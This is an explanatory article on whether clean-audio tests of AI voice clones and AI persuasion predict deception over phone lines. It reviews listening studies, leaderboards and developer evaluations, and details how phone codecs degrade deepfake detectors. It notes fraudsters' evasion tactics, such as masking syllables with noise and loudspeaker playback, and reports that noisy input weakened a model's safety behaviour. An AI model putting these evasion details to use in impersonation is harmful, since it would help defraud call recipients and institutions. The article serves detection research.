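# How well full-fidelity tests predict AI deception over phone calls, noise and low-resolution video

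## What current tests of AI impersonation and persuasion measure

A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. Commercial services can build one from a short recording. People who have lost their speech use clones to regain something like their own voice, and criminals use them to impersonate executives and relatives over the phone. Researchers measure how convincing clones are by playing clips to listeners. AI developers run related tests of how far their models can persuade or manipulate the people who talk to them.

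One of the first publicly reported frauds with a cloned voice took place in March 2019. The chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed to be his boss, the head of the firm's German parent company, who told him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), he recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. The South China Morning Post reported in *In AI first, voice-mimicking software used in a major heist* that he later wrote that the request was "rather strange", but the caller sounded so much like his boss that he thought he had to obey. After he paid, the fraudsters rang again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and a third time to ask for another payment. He refused because the reimbursement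 had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number, not because the voice made him suspicious.

The evidence that the voice was a clone is thinner than the case's fame suggests, consisting of what the victim remembered hearing and what his insurer, Euler Hermes, inferred. Rüdiger Kirsch, the insurer's fraud expert, believed that the criminals had used commercial software. He had tried one such product on his own voice and thought the copy sounded real. Tech Monitor noted in a later account of the case that victims rarely record these calls. The only criminal clip known to investigators at the time was a robotic-sounding voicemail that a client had passed to the security firm Nisos.

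The voice in the 2019 call, however it was produced, reached the executive through a channel, which means everything between the generator's output and the listener's ear. On a phone call, the channel includes the codec (which compresses speech for transmission and rebuilds it at the other end), the network, any noise along the way and the handset's small loudspeaker. Fraudsters may use the channel on purpose. According to the BBC News report *Fake voices 'help cyber-crooks steal cash'*, the security firm Symantec, which had seen three apparent cases of its own, said the criminals had covered the least convincing syllables with background noise. In the Nisos voicemail, by contrast, the complete absence of background noise was one of the things that seemed wrong to the investigators.

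Most published figures on how well AI voices fool people come from full-fidelity tests, which present a system's output without the compression, noise or loss of resolution found in real use. If a phone line hides the flaws of a voice clone, those figures understate the risk of fraud. But a poor line might also make people doubt genuine callers or make a good clone less convincing, in which case the figures could overstate the risk or be wrong in no consistent direction. The direction of the error depends first on what the tests measure.

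### The usual measures

The long-standing measure in speech synthesis is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings of a clip on a scale from 1 to 5. MOS measures quality, not whether listeners are deceived. A crackling recording of a real person can score badly even if nobody doubts that a person is speaking, and a smooth synthetic narrator can score well while fooling no one. The scale has also stopped separating the best systems. Design Arena calls it saturated in its *Audio Realism Benchmark*, a public leaderboard of synthetic voices.

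Many leaderboards have therefore moved to paired preference. A listener hears two clips of the same text and picks one, either the better one or the more human one. A statistical model (usually the Bradley-Terry model) turns thousands of such votes into a rating for each system, on the Elo scale familiar from chess. On that scale the probability that listeners prefer system A to system B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

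where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of the time. The rating is purely relative. A system can lead the table by a wide margin and still sound synthetic to everyone who hears it, unless recordings of real people compete in the same pool.

A real-or-fake judgement comes closer to deception. The listener hears one clip at a time and decides whether a person or a machine produced it. This gives the acceptance rate, the share of fake items that people judge to be real. An acceptance rate means little without its counterpart, the share of genuine clips that people judge to be real, because a listener who answers "real" every time accepts every fake without having been fooled by any of them. (Researchers use two further statistics, sensitivity and response bias, to separate how well people can tell the clips apart from which answer they lean towards.)

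In a same-speaker judgement, the listener hears two clips and decides whether the same person is talking in both. This task is the most similar of these to what the British executive did, though he compared the caller's voice with his memory of it from many conversations, rather than with a clip heard a few seconds earlier.

Automatic detectors have their own measure, the equal error rate (EER). A detector gives each clip a score, and its operator sets a threshold above which a clip counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine speech. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine clips flagged, so a detector with an EER of 5% misses one fake in twenty and flags one genuine clip in twenty. The EER is convenient for comparing detectors, but a bank would rarely want to run one at that threshold. If one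 call in a thousand were fake, a detector with a 5% EER would raise about fifty false alarms for every fake it caught.

Software cannot yet replace human listeners in judging synthetic speech. Minixhofer et al. (2026), in *TTSDS2*, compared 16 automatic measures with people's ratings. Only the measure they had designed themselves correlated above 0.50 with every kind of rating in every domain tested.

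### Two senses of "peak"

Any of these measures can capture peak realism, meaning how real a system's output seems under the best conditions. Those conditions include a good channel, with clean audio at a high sampling rate, a quiet room and good headphones. They also include selected samples, since an experimenter can generate a sentence several times, discard the versions with audible glitches and clean up what is left.

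Real fraud combines sample quality and channel quality differently from most tests. Someone who prepares a voicemail can regenerate a sentence until it sounds right and then send it over a bad line. Someone who uses a synthetic voice in a live call can't do this, because the victim hears each sentence once, as it comes out. A study that picks its samples carefully may therefore represent voicemail fairly but overstate how convincing the voice would be in a live call, whatever effect the phone network has.

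### Listening studies on clean speech

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used high-quality audio and did little selection. They cloned 220 American speakers, each from only two short recordings, with the instant cloning service of ElevenLabs, the company whose tool a magician had used to fake President Biden's voice for a robocall in January 2024. They stored all clips, real and cloned, at a sampling rate of 44 kHz, which preserves nearly the whole range of human hearing, whereas a traditional phone call carries roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz. They described no phone processing, although they were concerned about phone calls. Listeners used whatever headphones or speakers they had, so playback quality was not controlled.

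In the first experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and decided whether the speaker was the same. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, people answered "same" about 80% of the time, and the median listener did so for 83% of the pairs. The median was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for clips of two different people, whom the researchers had matched for similarity using voice-comparison software, so the listeners were not simply answering "same" to every pair.

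In the second experiment, another 300 people heard one clip at a time and classified it as real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones, an acceptance rate of about 39%, and 67.4% of the genuine speech. These results are compatible with the 80% from the first experiment, because a clone can sound enough like its target to pass as that person and still sound odd to a listener who is checking for AI. A phone victim is normally in the position of the first group, since nobody has suggested that the voice might be AI-generated. Barrington and colleagues also expected inattentive people to do worse than their volunteers.

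The clips averaged 5.4 seconds, and listeners were more accurate on longer clips and on spontaneous speech. In a follow-up with 30 people and 25 new clips, median accuracy was 57% on scripted speech, 77% on unscripted speech and 83% on clips that contained both, although the researchers could not fully separate the effect of a script from that of length. They advised people to keep a suspicious caller talking, ask open-ended questions and ignore background noise. Listeners in the two main experiments had mentioned background noise 79 times as a clue, but the noise level of the clips had no significant effect on accuracy.

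Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested synthetic voices using screened samples and clean audio. They examined whether the voices had reached "hyperrealism", an effect known from AI-generated faces, which people sometimes judge to be human more often than photographs of actual humans. They cloned 40 human voices from a research collection, using about four minutes of speech for each, and generated 40 generic voices not based on any particular person. Each voice read one sentence. The researchers regenerated any synthetic clip with an audible fault, then removed background noise, breaths and other stray sounds from all the human and synthetic clips. They justified this by noting that a deceiver would also screen the output.

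On average, the voice clones were not hyperrealistic, meaning listeners did not label them as human more often than real voices. When 50 British listeners heard clones mixed with human voices, they labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the human recordings as human, a gap too small to count as evidence of a real difference. In a later experiment, 50 new listeners heard clones, human voices and generic voices together, and labelled 70% of the clones, 72% of the human voices and 39% of the generic voices as human. Listeners could barely tell clones from humans, but they recognised generic voices as artificial more easily. A few clones scored as more real than the person they copied, but Lavan and colleagues did not test this formally, and each comparison rested on one short sentence per voice.

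The cleaning removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from the human recordings, and people listen for those sounds. The six clips that every listener in the Barrington experiment classified correctly were all real, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and plenty of "um" and "ah". The near-tie between clones and humans may therefore come partly from making the humans sound tidier than people normally do. If so, processing a recording can change whether listeners judge it to be real.

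Listeners' judgements of a clip also depend on the other clips they hear. The same 40 human recordings passed as human 81% of the time among generic voices but only 62% of the time among clones. Lavan and colleagues suspected that good fakes made listeners doubt everything they heard. A much larger study suggests that something similar has happened outside the laboratory. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game and compared them with an earlier round from 2021. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They interpret this as growing distrust of real recordings. The fall could partly reflect a change of material, because some of the genuine clips came from a collection that did not exist in 2021.

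| Study | Fakes | Fakes judged real | Genuine clips judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Clones | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first experiments | Generic voices | 41% | 81% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first experiments | Clones | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, combined experiment | Clones | 70% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong, 2021 round | 13 systems | 27% | 73% |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 round | 138 systems | 29% | 64% |

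These acceptance rates range from 27% to 70%, and a phone line doesn't explain the differences. The game pooled old and new systems; for commercial services alone, its acceptance rate was about 39%, the same as in the Barrington experiment. The game also showed players the systems that fooled people most more often than the easy ones, which is another way a test can end up with peak samples. It told players the right answer after every clip, which helped them improve. With this much variation, comparing studies would reveal a codec's effect only if it were large. Isolating the effect requires an experiment that plays the same clips with and without the channel.

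None of these experiments used voices that the listeners knew well. Lavan and colleagues thought that a clone that fools strangers might not fool a friend or partner, who remembers the original voice in much more detail. However, the executive in the 2019 case knew his boss and still accepted the voice.

### Public leaderboards

Leaderboards that rank synthetic voices generally do test clean audio. Artificial Analysis converts every clip to the same playback format and loudness so that differences in volume or encoding cannot sway the votes, according to its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. It also recommends that voters in its *Speech Arena* use high-quality headphones in a quiet space. This is sensible for comparing generators, since a phone channel would only add noise, but the ranking cannot show whether the systems would keep the same order over a phone call. In one part of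 the arena, every system clones the same professionally recorded voices, but voters choose the clip they prefer rather than judge how closely it resembles the original speaker.

Design Arena comes closer to a phone call, but only in its script. Its 500 private prompts include turns from simulated calls between bank staff and customers, with hesitations and false starts left in, and voters pick the clip that sounds more human. Some clips are human readings of the same prompts, so the results show how often each system beats a real person. A system that wins half of those contests would be indistinguishable from the human readers by this test. The published method includes no codec or line noise, and the human readers are reading out someone else's hesitations, which may make them sound less natural than a person on an actual call.

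TTS Arena, where visitors type a line and vote between two anonymous voices, also plays the output directly. Scale AI, a data company, came closer to ordinary use in March 2026 with Voice Showdown, in which people vote during their own spoken conversations with AI models. The test therefore includes people's own phones and surroundings. After the vote, the app switches them to the model they preferred, which discourages careless answers, according to VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown, the first real-world benchmark for voice AI*. But voters know that both voices are machines, so the votes measure which assistant people like rather than whom they would believe.

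### Developers and government evaluators

Developers' safety frameworks mostly treat persuasion and manipulation as something a model does to the person talking with it. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks and defined it, without specifying a medium, as the power to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions with the model. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, and Google DeepMind (2026) said it bases its tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on its manipulation experiments. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses.

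Much persuasion research is done in writing. In the UK AI Security Institute's large 2025 experiments on political persuasion, people exchanged typed messages with chatbots, and in Anthropic's 2024 study they read short written arguments. In text chat, the words reach the reader's screen exactly as the model produced them, both in tests and in real use, so a test doesn't need to simulate a codec or any other effect of the channel. The results may still fail to carry over to real use for reasons unrelated to fidelity, such as paid participants reading to the end.

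The objection does apply to persuasion by voice. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Some listened to an audio clip made by the model or a human, others talked with the model or another person, and OpenAI measured how far their party preferences shifted. The model's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. A week later, little of either effect remained. OpenAI rated the model's voice as a low risk and its text as a medium one. It reported no phone processing, so the comparison holds only for clean speech. A phone line could change the effects of both model and human speech, and the ratio between them might stay the same.

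OpenAI no longer treats persuasion as one of its tracked categories. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), published in July for a new generation of voice models that can listen and speak at the same time, covers biological and chemical risk, AI self-improvement and cybersecurity. Testers also tried to get the models to impersonate people and help with scams, and OpenAI found that voice cloning and impersonation stayed within its policies by default. This result concerns whether the product will imitate someone on request. The card gives no figure for how many people would believe the imitation. Its main spoken tests also score the safety of the model's response.

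When these evaluations include poor audio, they mostly apply it to what the model hears. In 2024, OpenAI's testers found anecdotal evidence that low-quality sound, background noise and echoes in a user's speech could weaken GPT-4o's safety behaviour. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice AI, includes noise and conversational conditions in its speech recognition tests, which expose failures that established benchmarks on clean speech miss. Researchers have therefore already found that clean tests overstate how well models handle human speech. A corresponding test of how people respond to AI speech would add noise to the model's own voice.

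## What phone networks remove from a voice, and what automatic detectors lose

Suppose a fraudster generates the sentence "Please send the payment before six" in a cloned voice and plays it over a phone call. The audio file may hold frequencies up to 22,000 Hz, as the clips in the Barrington experiments could. Before the sentence reaches the victim, a traditional phone line discards most of that range, and a mobile codec rebuilds the rest from a compact description. Some of the discarded detail might have revealed that the voice was cloned. Engineers have studied this loss mainly with automatic detectors, because a program can judge 100,000 coded clips far more easily than people can. Detectors also use traces that nobody can hear, so their results show how a phone line changes the signal, but only indirectly how many more people the clone would fool.

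### One sentence through a phone call

The sentence can change before it enters the network. The fraudster can send the file to the phone by cable or Bluetooth, or play it from a loudspeaker beside the phone. A loudspeaker alters the tone, and the room adds echo and noise. The phone then processes the sound as it would any caller's voice, usually by evening out the volume and suppressing steady noise.

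The phone then samples the sound wave, measuring it at regular intervals. A digital signal can only carry frequencies below half its sampling rate. A traditional call uses 8,000 samples a second, so nothing above 4,000 Hz gets through, and a band-pass filter narrows the range further, to roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz. Most of the energy in the "s" of "send" and "six" lies above that range. The remaining hiss sounds much like an "f", which is one reason people spell out their names on the phone. The filter also removes the fundamental, the frequency at which the vocal folds vibrate (around 100 Hz for many men and 200 Hz for many women). Listeners still hear the right pitch because the spacing of the overtones implies it.

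The codec then turns the samples into bits. G.711, the long-standing codec of landline networks, codes each sample separately, using 8 bits. Eight bits allow 256 values, and G.711 packs them more densely near zero so that quiet sounds keep their detail. In the version used in North America and Japan, known as μ-law, a sample x between −1 and 1 becomes approximately

F(x) = sgn(x) · ln(1 + 255|x|) / ln(256)

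before rounding. A sample at 1% of the maximum lands 23% of the way up the scale. (Most other countries use a similar curve, A-law.) The cost is 64,000 bits a second, and apart from a faint rounding noise, the wave inside the phone band arrives intact.

Mobile networks needed something much cheaper. GSM full-rate, the original codec of second-generation mobile phones, uses 13 kbit/s, and its successor AMR uses between 4.75 and 12.2. Both send a model of the speaker's vocal tract and of the sound that excites it. The encoder cuts the speech into frames of 20 milliseconds, or 160 samples, and finds the coefficients a₁ to aₚ that best predict each sample from the ones before it:

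s[n] = a₁s[n−1] + a₂s[n−2] + … + aₚs[n−p] + e[n].

GSM full-rate uses eight coefficients and AMR uses ten. In each codec, the coefficients describe a filter with roughly the same resonances as the speaker's throat and mouth. The remainder, e[n], is the excitation, which corresponds to the buzz of the vocal folds in the vowel of "please" and the rush of air in the "s" of "six".

Most of the saving in bits comes from coding the excitation coarsely. Because the buzz repeats, the encoder can describe much of it with a delay and a volume. GSM full-rate then keeps about one in three samples of the remainder, while AMR replaces the remainder with a few pulses. To choose the pulses, the AMR encoder synthesises speech from many candidate patterns and keeps the closest match, giving extra weight to errors that people would notice. A frame that takes 1,280 bits in G.711 takes 260 in GSM full-rate and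 at most 244 in AMR.

At the other end, the decoder passes the coarse excitation through the filter to produce sound, so every voice on such a call, human or not, is partly synthetic when it reaches the listener. Small irregularities that a voice generator left in the waveform may disappear because the codec allocates no bits to them. Genuine speech picks up traces of synthesis.

Newer codecs keep more of the voice. AMR-WB, which many phone companies sell as "HD voice", takes 16,000 samples a second and carries roughly 50 to 7,000 Hz, so it keeps the fundamental and much of the "s" sound. It still relies on a vocal-tract model, and above 6,400 Hz the decoder fills in shaped noise. EVS, a codec for 4G and 5G calls, and Opus, which is common in internet calls, can carry almost the full range of hearing when the bitrate is high enough. They can also switch from the vocal-tract model to coding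 the spectrum directly. If one of the phones, or a network between them, doesn't support the codec, the call usually falls back to narrowband.

Some packets arrive too late or not at all. If the packet with the start of "six" is lost, the decoder fills the gap by extending the previous frame's filter and pitch, and fades the sound out if the loss continues. During pauses, many mobile phones stop sending speech and transmit only an occasional description of the background noise, from which the receiving phone generates "comfort noise". The handset's small speaker reproduces little bass, and the listener hears it over any noise around them.

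Phone networks usually leave the words recognisable. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) lists measurements for 4,524 short clips that the voice-testing company Podonos sent through common phone codecs. PESQ automatically estimates how listeners would rate the coded clip against the original, with a maximum score of about 4.5. The word error rate comes from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser.

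| Codec | Band | Bitrate (kbit/s) | PESQ | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G.711 μ-law | Narrow | 64 | 4.44 | 5.3% |
| G.711 A-law | Narrow | 64 | 4.44 | 4.4% |
| AMR | Narrow | 12.2 | 4.07 | 8.4% |
| G.729 | Narrow | 8 | 3.71 | 6.4% |
| GSM full-rate | Narrow | 13 | 3.51 | 11.0% |
| EVS | Wide | 24.4 | 4.05 | 2.0% |
| AMR-WB | Wide | 23.85 | 3.72 | 3.2% |
| EVS | Wide | 13.2 | 3.69 | 4.0% |
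| AMR-WB | Wide | 12.65 | 3.27 | 4.0% |

Word error rates are lower for wideband speech than for narrowband, but PESQ scores for the two are not comparable. GSM full-rate does worse than AMR despite using more bits, so bitrate alone does not reliably predict what a codec removes from speech.

### Traces of synthesis that reach the other end

A narrowband call removes any fault in the highest frequencies of a fake voice. This may matter a good deal, because Yang, Das and Li found that high frequencies carried the most telling differences between real and synthetic speech, as cited in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026).

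Odd timing, by contrast, passes through any codec, since coding doesn't change when words are spoken. *Deepfake voice detection in telecom networks* (Kiernan, Skiba and Bergstrand, 2026), an article from the network supplier Ericsson, describes synthetic calls as having uniform timing, overly smooth harmonics and clean pauses. It proposes that phone networks look for these signs, but reports no measurements of how often the signs occur. Clean pauses are easy to hide, because playing the voice through a loudspeaker fills them with room sound. Symantec reported in 2019 that criminals were adding background noise. Kiernan and colleagues say artificial noise tends to vary less than a real environment, though they expect attackers to improve.

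Sukhdeve and colleagues measured spectral features in clips from ASVspoof, a series of public competitions in detecting fake speech. They started with 25,380 clean clips from the 2019 competition, of which 2,580 were genuine and the rest came from six synthesis or voice-conversion systems. For each clip they computed 36 features. Eight described the formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth that distinguish one vowel from another. Another 21 summarised the spectrum in finer detail, and seven covered pitch, loudness and duration.

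Of the 36 features, 33 differed significantly between real and fake speech. With so many clips, though, even a tiny difference is significant, so the researchers also measured the size of each one with the rank-biserial correlation:

r = P(real > fake) − P(real < fake).

An r of 0 means that neither real nor fake clips tend to score higher on a feature, and 1 means that every real clip scores higher than every fake. Only four features had an r above 0.5 in absolute value. They were the average frequency, bandwidth and variability of the first formant, the voice's lowest resonance, and its ratio to the second formant. Average frequency had the highest r, 0.71, which means that a real clip drawn at random would score higher than a random fake about 85% of the time. The first formant averaged 666 Hz in real speech and 553 Hz in fake speech, both well inside the phone band.

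To see how much of such a difference a codec uses up, Sukhdeve and colleagues coded the same clips and calculated a relative gap loss for each feature f and codec c:

L_c(f) = 100 × |δ_c(f)| / |μ_real(f) − μ_fake(f)|.

The ratio is the codec's shift in a feature divided by the gap between the real and fake averages in clean speech. For the first formant, that gap is 113 Hz, so a codec that shifted the average by 20 Hz would have a ratio of about 18%. The music formats MP3 and AAC had ratios of 1% to 10% for most of the four features. G.711 had ratios of 13% to 51%, although it preserves the waveform in its band almost perfectly. Part of that shift comes from lost bandwidth, since reducing the sampling rate to 8,000 Hz and restoring it, without any codec, also shifted the first formant.

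The formula can overstate the damage a codec does. If a codec shifts real and fake speech by the same 20 Hz, the difference between them stays the same. A detector with a threshold set for clean speech would make more mistakes, but adjusting the threshold would prevent them.

Sukhdeve and colleagues then trained two simple detectors on clean speech, one with all 36 features and one with only the four first-formant features. They tested both on the 181,566 clips of ASVspoof 2021, which come from 13 systems absent from the training clips and cover seven conditions, including an end-to-end telephone connection (PSTN). The 36-feature detector's EER rose from 9.5% on the clean development clips to 23.5%, while the four-feature detector's rose from 17.0% to 22.9%, so the 36-feature detector no longer had an advantage.

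Codecs account for less than half of that rise. The full set already had an EER of 18.0% in the one uncompressed condition of the seven, so unfamiliar fakes and recordings explain 8.5 of the 14 points. The researchers also trained AASIST, a widely used neural network for detecting fake speech, on the same clean clips.

| Condition | All 36 features | Four first-formant features | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
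| Uncompressed | 18.0% | 21.6% | 23.7% |
| G.722 (wideband) | 18.2% | 22.4% | 26.0% |
| Opus (wideband) | 20.8% | 21.8% | 36.8% |
| G.711 A-law | 25.0% | 23.1% | 23.9% |
| G.711 μ-law | 28.1% | 25.0% | 24.5% |
| GSM full-rate | 24.1% | 22.3% | 35.8% |
| Telephone network | 31.1% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| All conditions | 23.5% | 22.9% | 30.7% |

Over the telephone connection, AASIST did little better than chance, while the four-feature detector did exactly as well as on uncompressed speech. How much a detector loses depends on which traces it had learned to use, so the most damaging codec differs between detectors. Opus keeps the upper frequencies, yet it hurt AASIST's performance far more than G.711 did, whereas the 36-feature detector did worse with G.711 than with Opus.

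The first formant's stability is physically plausible, because GSM-type codecs use many of their bits to describe resonances. But Sukhdeve and colleagues caution that they may have measured the stability of their formant tracker, the software that estimates the resonances, rather than of the resonances themselves. The tracker fits a linear-prediction model much like the one inside a GSM codec, so it could return steady values for speech that has changed in other ways. They mention an earlier study in which a mobile codec affected the first formant least, whichever of two trackers was used, but settling the question would require synthetic speech with known formants.

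Even if the cue is real, it may not last. One of the six systems in the training set produced an average first formant of 660 Hz, almost the same as real speech. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* notes that the 2019 attacks predate ElevenLabs and the other tools people now use to clone voices. With an error rate above 20%, the four features would be useless as a detector on their own anyway. The researchers propose using them to explain a verdict to a court or a fraud investigator.

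### Whether bandwidth or coding does the damage

A narrowband call both cuts the frequency range and encodes what remains, so the comparison above doesn't show which harms detection more. In 2017, Delgado, Todisco and colleagues separated the two effects in *Impact of bandwidth and channel variation on presentation attack detection for speaker verification*. They tested two simple detectors on fake speech from the 2015 ASVspoof competition, first using the original recordings, then filtering them to the phone band, and finally adding a codec.

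The better detector on the original recordings had an EER of 0.05%, which filtering raised to 9.92%. The researchers then retuned its sound analysis for finer resolution in time and coarser resolution in frequency, and its EER on the same filtered speech fell to 0.16%, so nearly all the evidence had survived the filter. Adding A-law coding, as on a landline, raised the EER to 1.86%, and adding AMR at about 7 kbit/s instead raised it to 12.96%. The other detector's EER also rose, from 1.44% on filtered speech to 6.05% with A-law and 11.09% with AMR. Both simulated lines used the same filter, so the difference between them comes from the codecs. Delgado and colleagues thought AMR's heavy compression had probably removed components the detectors needed.

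But filtering helped the detector with the 0.05% error on synthetic speech recognise replayed recordings of real people. Its error on that task fell from 3.27% to 2.07% with the narrowband version.

Klein, Tak and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about source tracing, the task of identifying which system generated a fake, which can help investigators link separate frauds. In *The Effect of Telephony Transmission on Source Tracing of Audio Deepfakes*, they measured the effects of lower bandwidth and of codecs separately, and codecs caused most of the loss. This would make sense if each generator can be identified by fine detail across the spectrum, because a filter preserves that detail within the phone band while a low-bitrate codec alters it.

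Filtering a clip to 300–3,400 Hz is therefore a poor substitute for a mobile call when testing AI voices. The filter reproduces the familiar telephone sound but skips the step that caused most of the damage in both studies.

### Lower bitrates and neural codecs

In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) compressed each clip with MP3, AAC or Opus, chosen at random, at four bitrates from 96 down to 12 kbit/s. One of their test sets was In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake speech found online. Their baseline detector was a large pretrained speech model that they had adapted to the task with uncompressed clips. Its EER was 8.3% on the original In-the-Wild files and 8.0% at 48 kbit/s, so moderate compression had almost no effect. The EER rose to 10.9% at 24 kbit/s and 25.1% at 12 kbit/s.

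The result does not apply directly to phone calls, even though 12 kbit/s is close to the rate of GSM full-rate or AMR. MP3 and AAC were designed for music at much higher rates and perform poorly at 12 kbit/s, while phone codecs were designed for rates that low. Only Opus, which makes up a third of the mixture, is in common use for calls.

The same researchers also tested seven neural codecs, which replace the hand-designed encoder and decoder with trained neural networks and can compress speech to very low bitrates. Many recent voice generators also contain a neural codec. They produce a sequence of symbols that the codec's decoder turns into sound, so their fake speech has the same last processing step as real speech that has passed through a neural codec. Averaged over the seven codecs, the baseline's error on In-the-Wild was 23.5%, about the same as for ordinary compression at 12 kbit/s.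 On Fake-or-Real, another public test set, the average error was 41.9%.

Detectors trained to recognise neural codecs did worst. Some developers cannot access the generators whose output they want to detect, so they train detectors on real speech that they have passed through a neural codec and labelled as fake. One such detector had an EER of 1.0% on the original Fake-or-Real clips and 51.2%, no better than chance, after neural compression. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that these detectors have learned to treat the codec as the sign of a fake, so they would probably flag a genuine caller on a line that uses a neural codec.

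An overall error rate cannot show whether a codec makes real speech look fake or fake speech look real. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, separated the two by coding only one side of the comparison at a time. Writing C for the codec, they calculated

H₁ = EER(C(real), fake) and H₂ = EER(real, C(fake)).

A high H₁ means that coding makes genuine speech resemble a fake, and a high H₂ means that coding hides the traces of a fake. For the AASIST detector, the codecs DAC and EnCodec had a high H₁ and a low H₂ at low bitrates. X-Codec, which also encodes information about the content of speech, had a low H₁ and a high H₂.

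At 0.5 kbit/s, DAC raised AASIST's overall EER to 63.5%, so the detector got more clips wrong than right. Ordinary phone calls don't use a rate this low. Kim and colleagues then retrained DAC to keep the features that AASIST relies on, without raising the bitrate. AASIST's error fell to 13.7%, and that of RawNet2, a detector not used in the retraining, fell from 25.7% to 13.2%. At low bitrates the retrained codec also scored better than the original on two automatic measures of sound quality, so cleaner sound may explain part of the improvement. But a version retrained only for sound quality scored about the same on those measures, which suggests that a codec can preserve evidence of a clip's origin with little loss of sound quality.

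### How much detectors recover with training

Most of these detectors were trained on clean speech before being applied to coded speech. Such a detector can fail because the codec has destroyed the evidence, or because the evidence survives in a form that was absent from the training data, which engineers call mismatch. Retraining on coded speech can partly distinguish these two causes, because a detector cannot learn to use evidence that no longer exists.

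Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework*, trained several detectors on speech from six codecs, including AMR-WB, EVS and Opus, with up to 20% of packets missing. AASIST, which had failed badly on the telephone connection after training on clean speech, had an EER of 0.26% on coded speech with no packet loss and 0.77% with a fifth of the packets missing. It did slightly worse on clean speech (0.33%) than on coded speech with no packet loss, which is hard to explain except by a mismatch between training and test audio, since its training had included no clean clips.

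The recovery was weaker for conditions missing from the training. When Shi and colleagues left some codecs, packet-loss rates or both out of the training, their own detector's error ranged from 0.5% to 10.3%, depending on the input features and how much they had left out. Their experiments also used only wideband speech, so they do not show that training can recover evidence from an old GSM line. Error rates below 1% also suggest that the fakes in the test resembled those in the training data.

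Abdullah and colleagues got mixed results from retraining with neural codecs. They trained a detector to produce the same internal representation for a clip before and after coding. On Fake-or-Real, its error at 12 kbit/s fell from 35.8% to 7.4%. On In-the-Wild, it stayed at about 25%, and the error on uncompressed clips rose from 8.3% to 18.0%. Training with a single codec avoided that rise in some cases but brought only small gains on In-the-Wild. Making a detector more robust to coding on one collection may therefore reduce its accuracy on another.

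Detectors don't always need to be trained on real calls. Klein and colleagues distorted clean training clips, for instance by randomly reducing the precision of the audio samples. For source tracing, this could work better than training on speech from phone lines, with a relative reduction in equal error rate (EER) of 20.1%.

The most realistic evidence comes from Microsoft, in a later paper by Héctor Delgado, the lead author of the 2017 study. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025) argues that most research covers only the first stage of an attack, the generated file, and leaves out how the fraudster gets it into a call and what happens in the conversation. To study the conversation, the researchers had 80 people in several countries role-play genuine and fraudulent calls to a call centre. The participants chose their own voice generators, used at least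 16 types of phone and five types of loudspeaker, and improvised around scripts. The researchers used the resulting 2,263 call segments, 1,120 of which contained a fake voice, only for testing.

For training, the team built a separate set of about 70,000 clips by sending synthetic speech through real phone calls, either electronically or from a loudspeaker. They judged each detector by how many fakes it missed when allowed to flag 1% of genuine speech, which is closer to a bank's needs than an EER. Detectors trained only on ordinary research collections did much worse on the role-played calls than on the usual tests. The missing upper frequencies cannot explain the drop, because the team had reduced all the audio, including the training clips, to 8,000 samples a second.

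Adding the phone-call clips to the training data, along with speech processed by neural codecs and similar components, improved detection by 57% on the role-played calls. The training data mattered more than the detector's size. A network with 3.6 million parameters trained on all the material outperformed networks nearly 90 times as large that had only the research collections. The fully trained detector with the best overall results caught 88.2% of the fakes that callers had fed in electronically and 76.3% of those they had played through a loudspeaker, although its training had included both. The call may have destroyed some of the evidence the detector needed, but new generators and phones could also account for part of the remaining loss. Holding a phone up to a speaker, which was harder to detect, is also the cheapest method available to a fraudster.

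### The Podonos benchmark

These detectors are mostly research systems. Banks and phone companies buy commercial ones, whose makers commonly advertise about 99% accuracy on their own test material. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* scores commercial detectors on the same 4,524 clips, and only Podonos has the labels. Half the clips are real and half come from recent voice generators. The clips are in six file formats, some of which compress the sound, but the main test doesn't pass them through a phone filter or phone codec.

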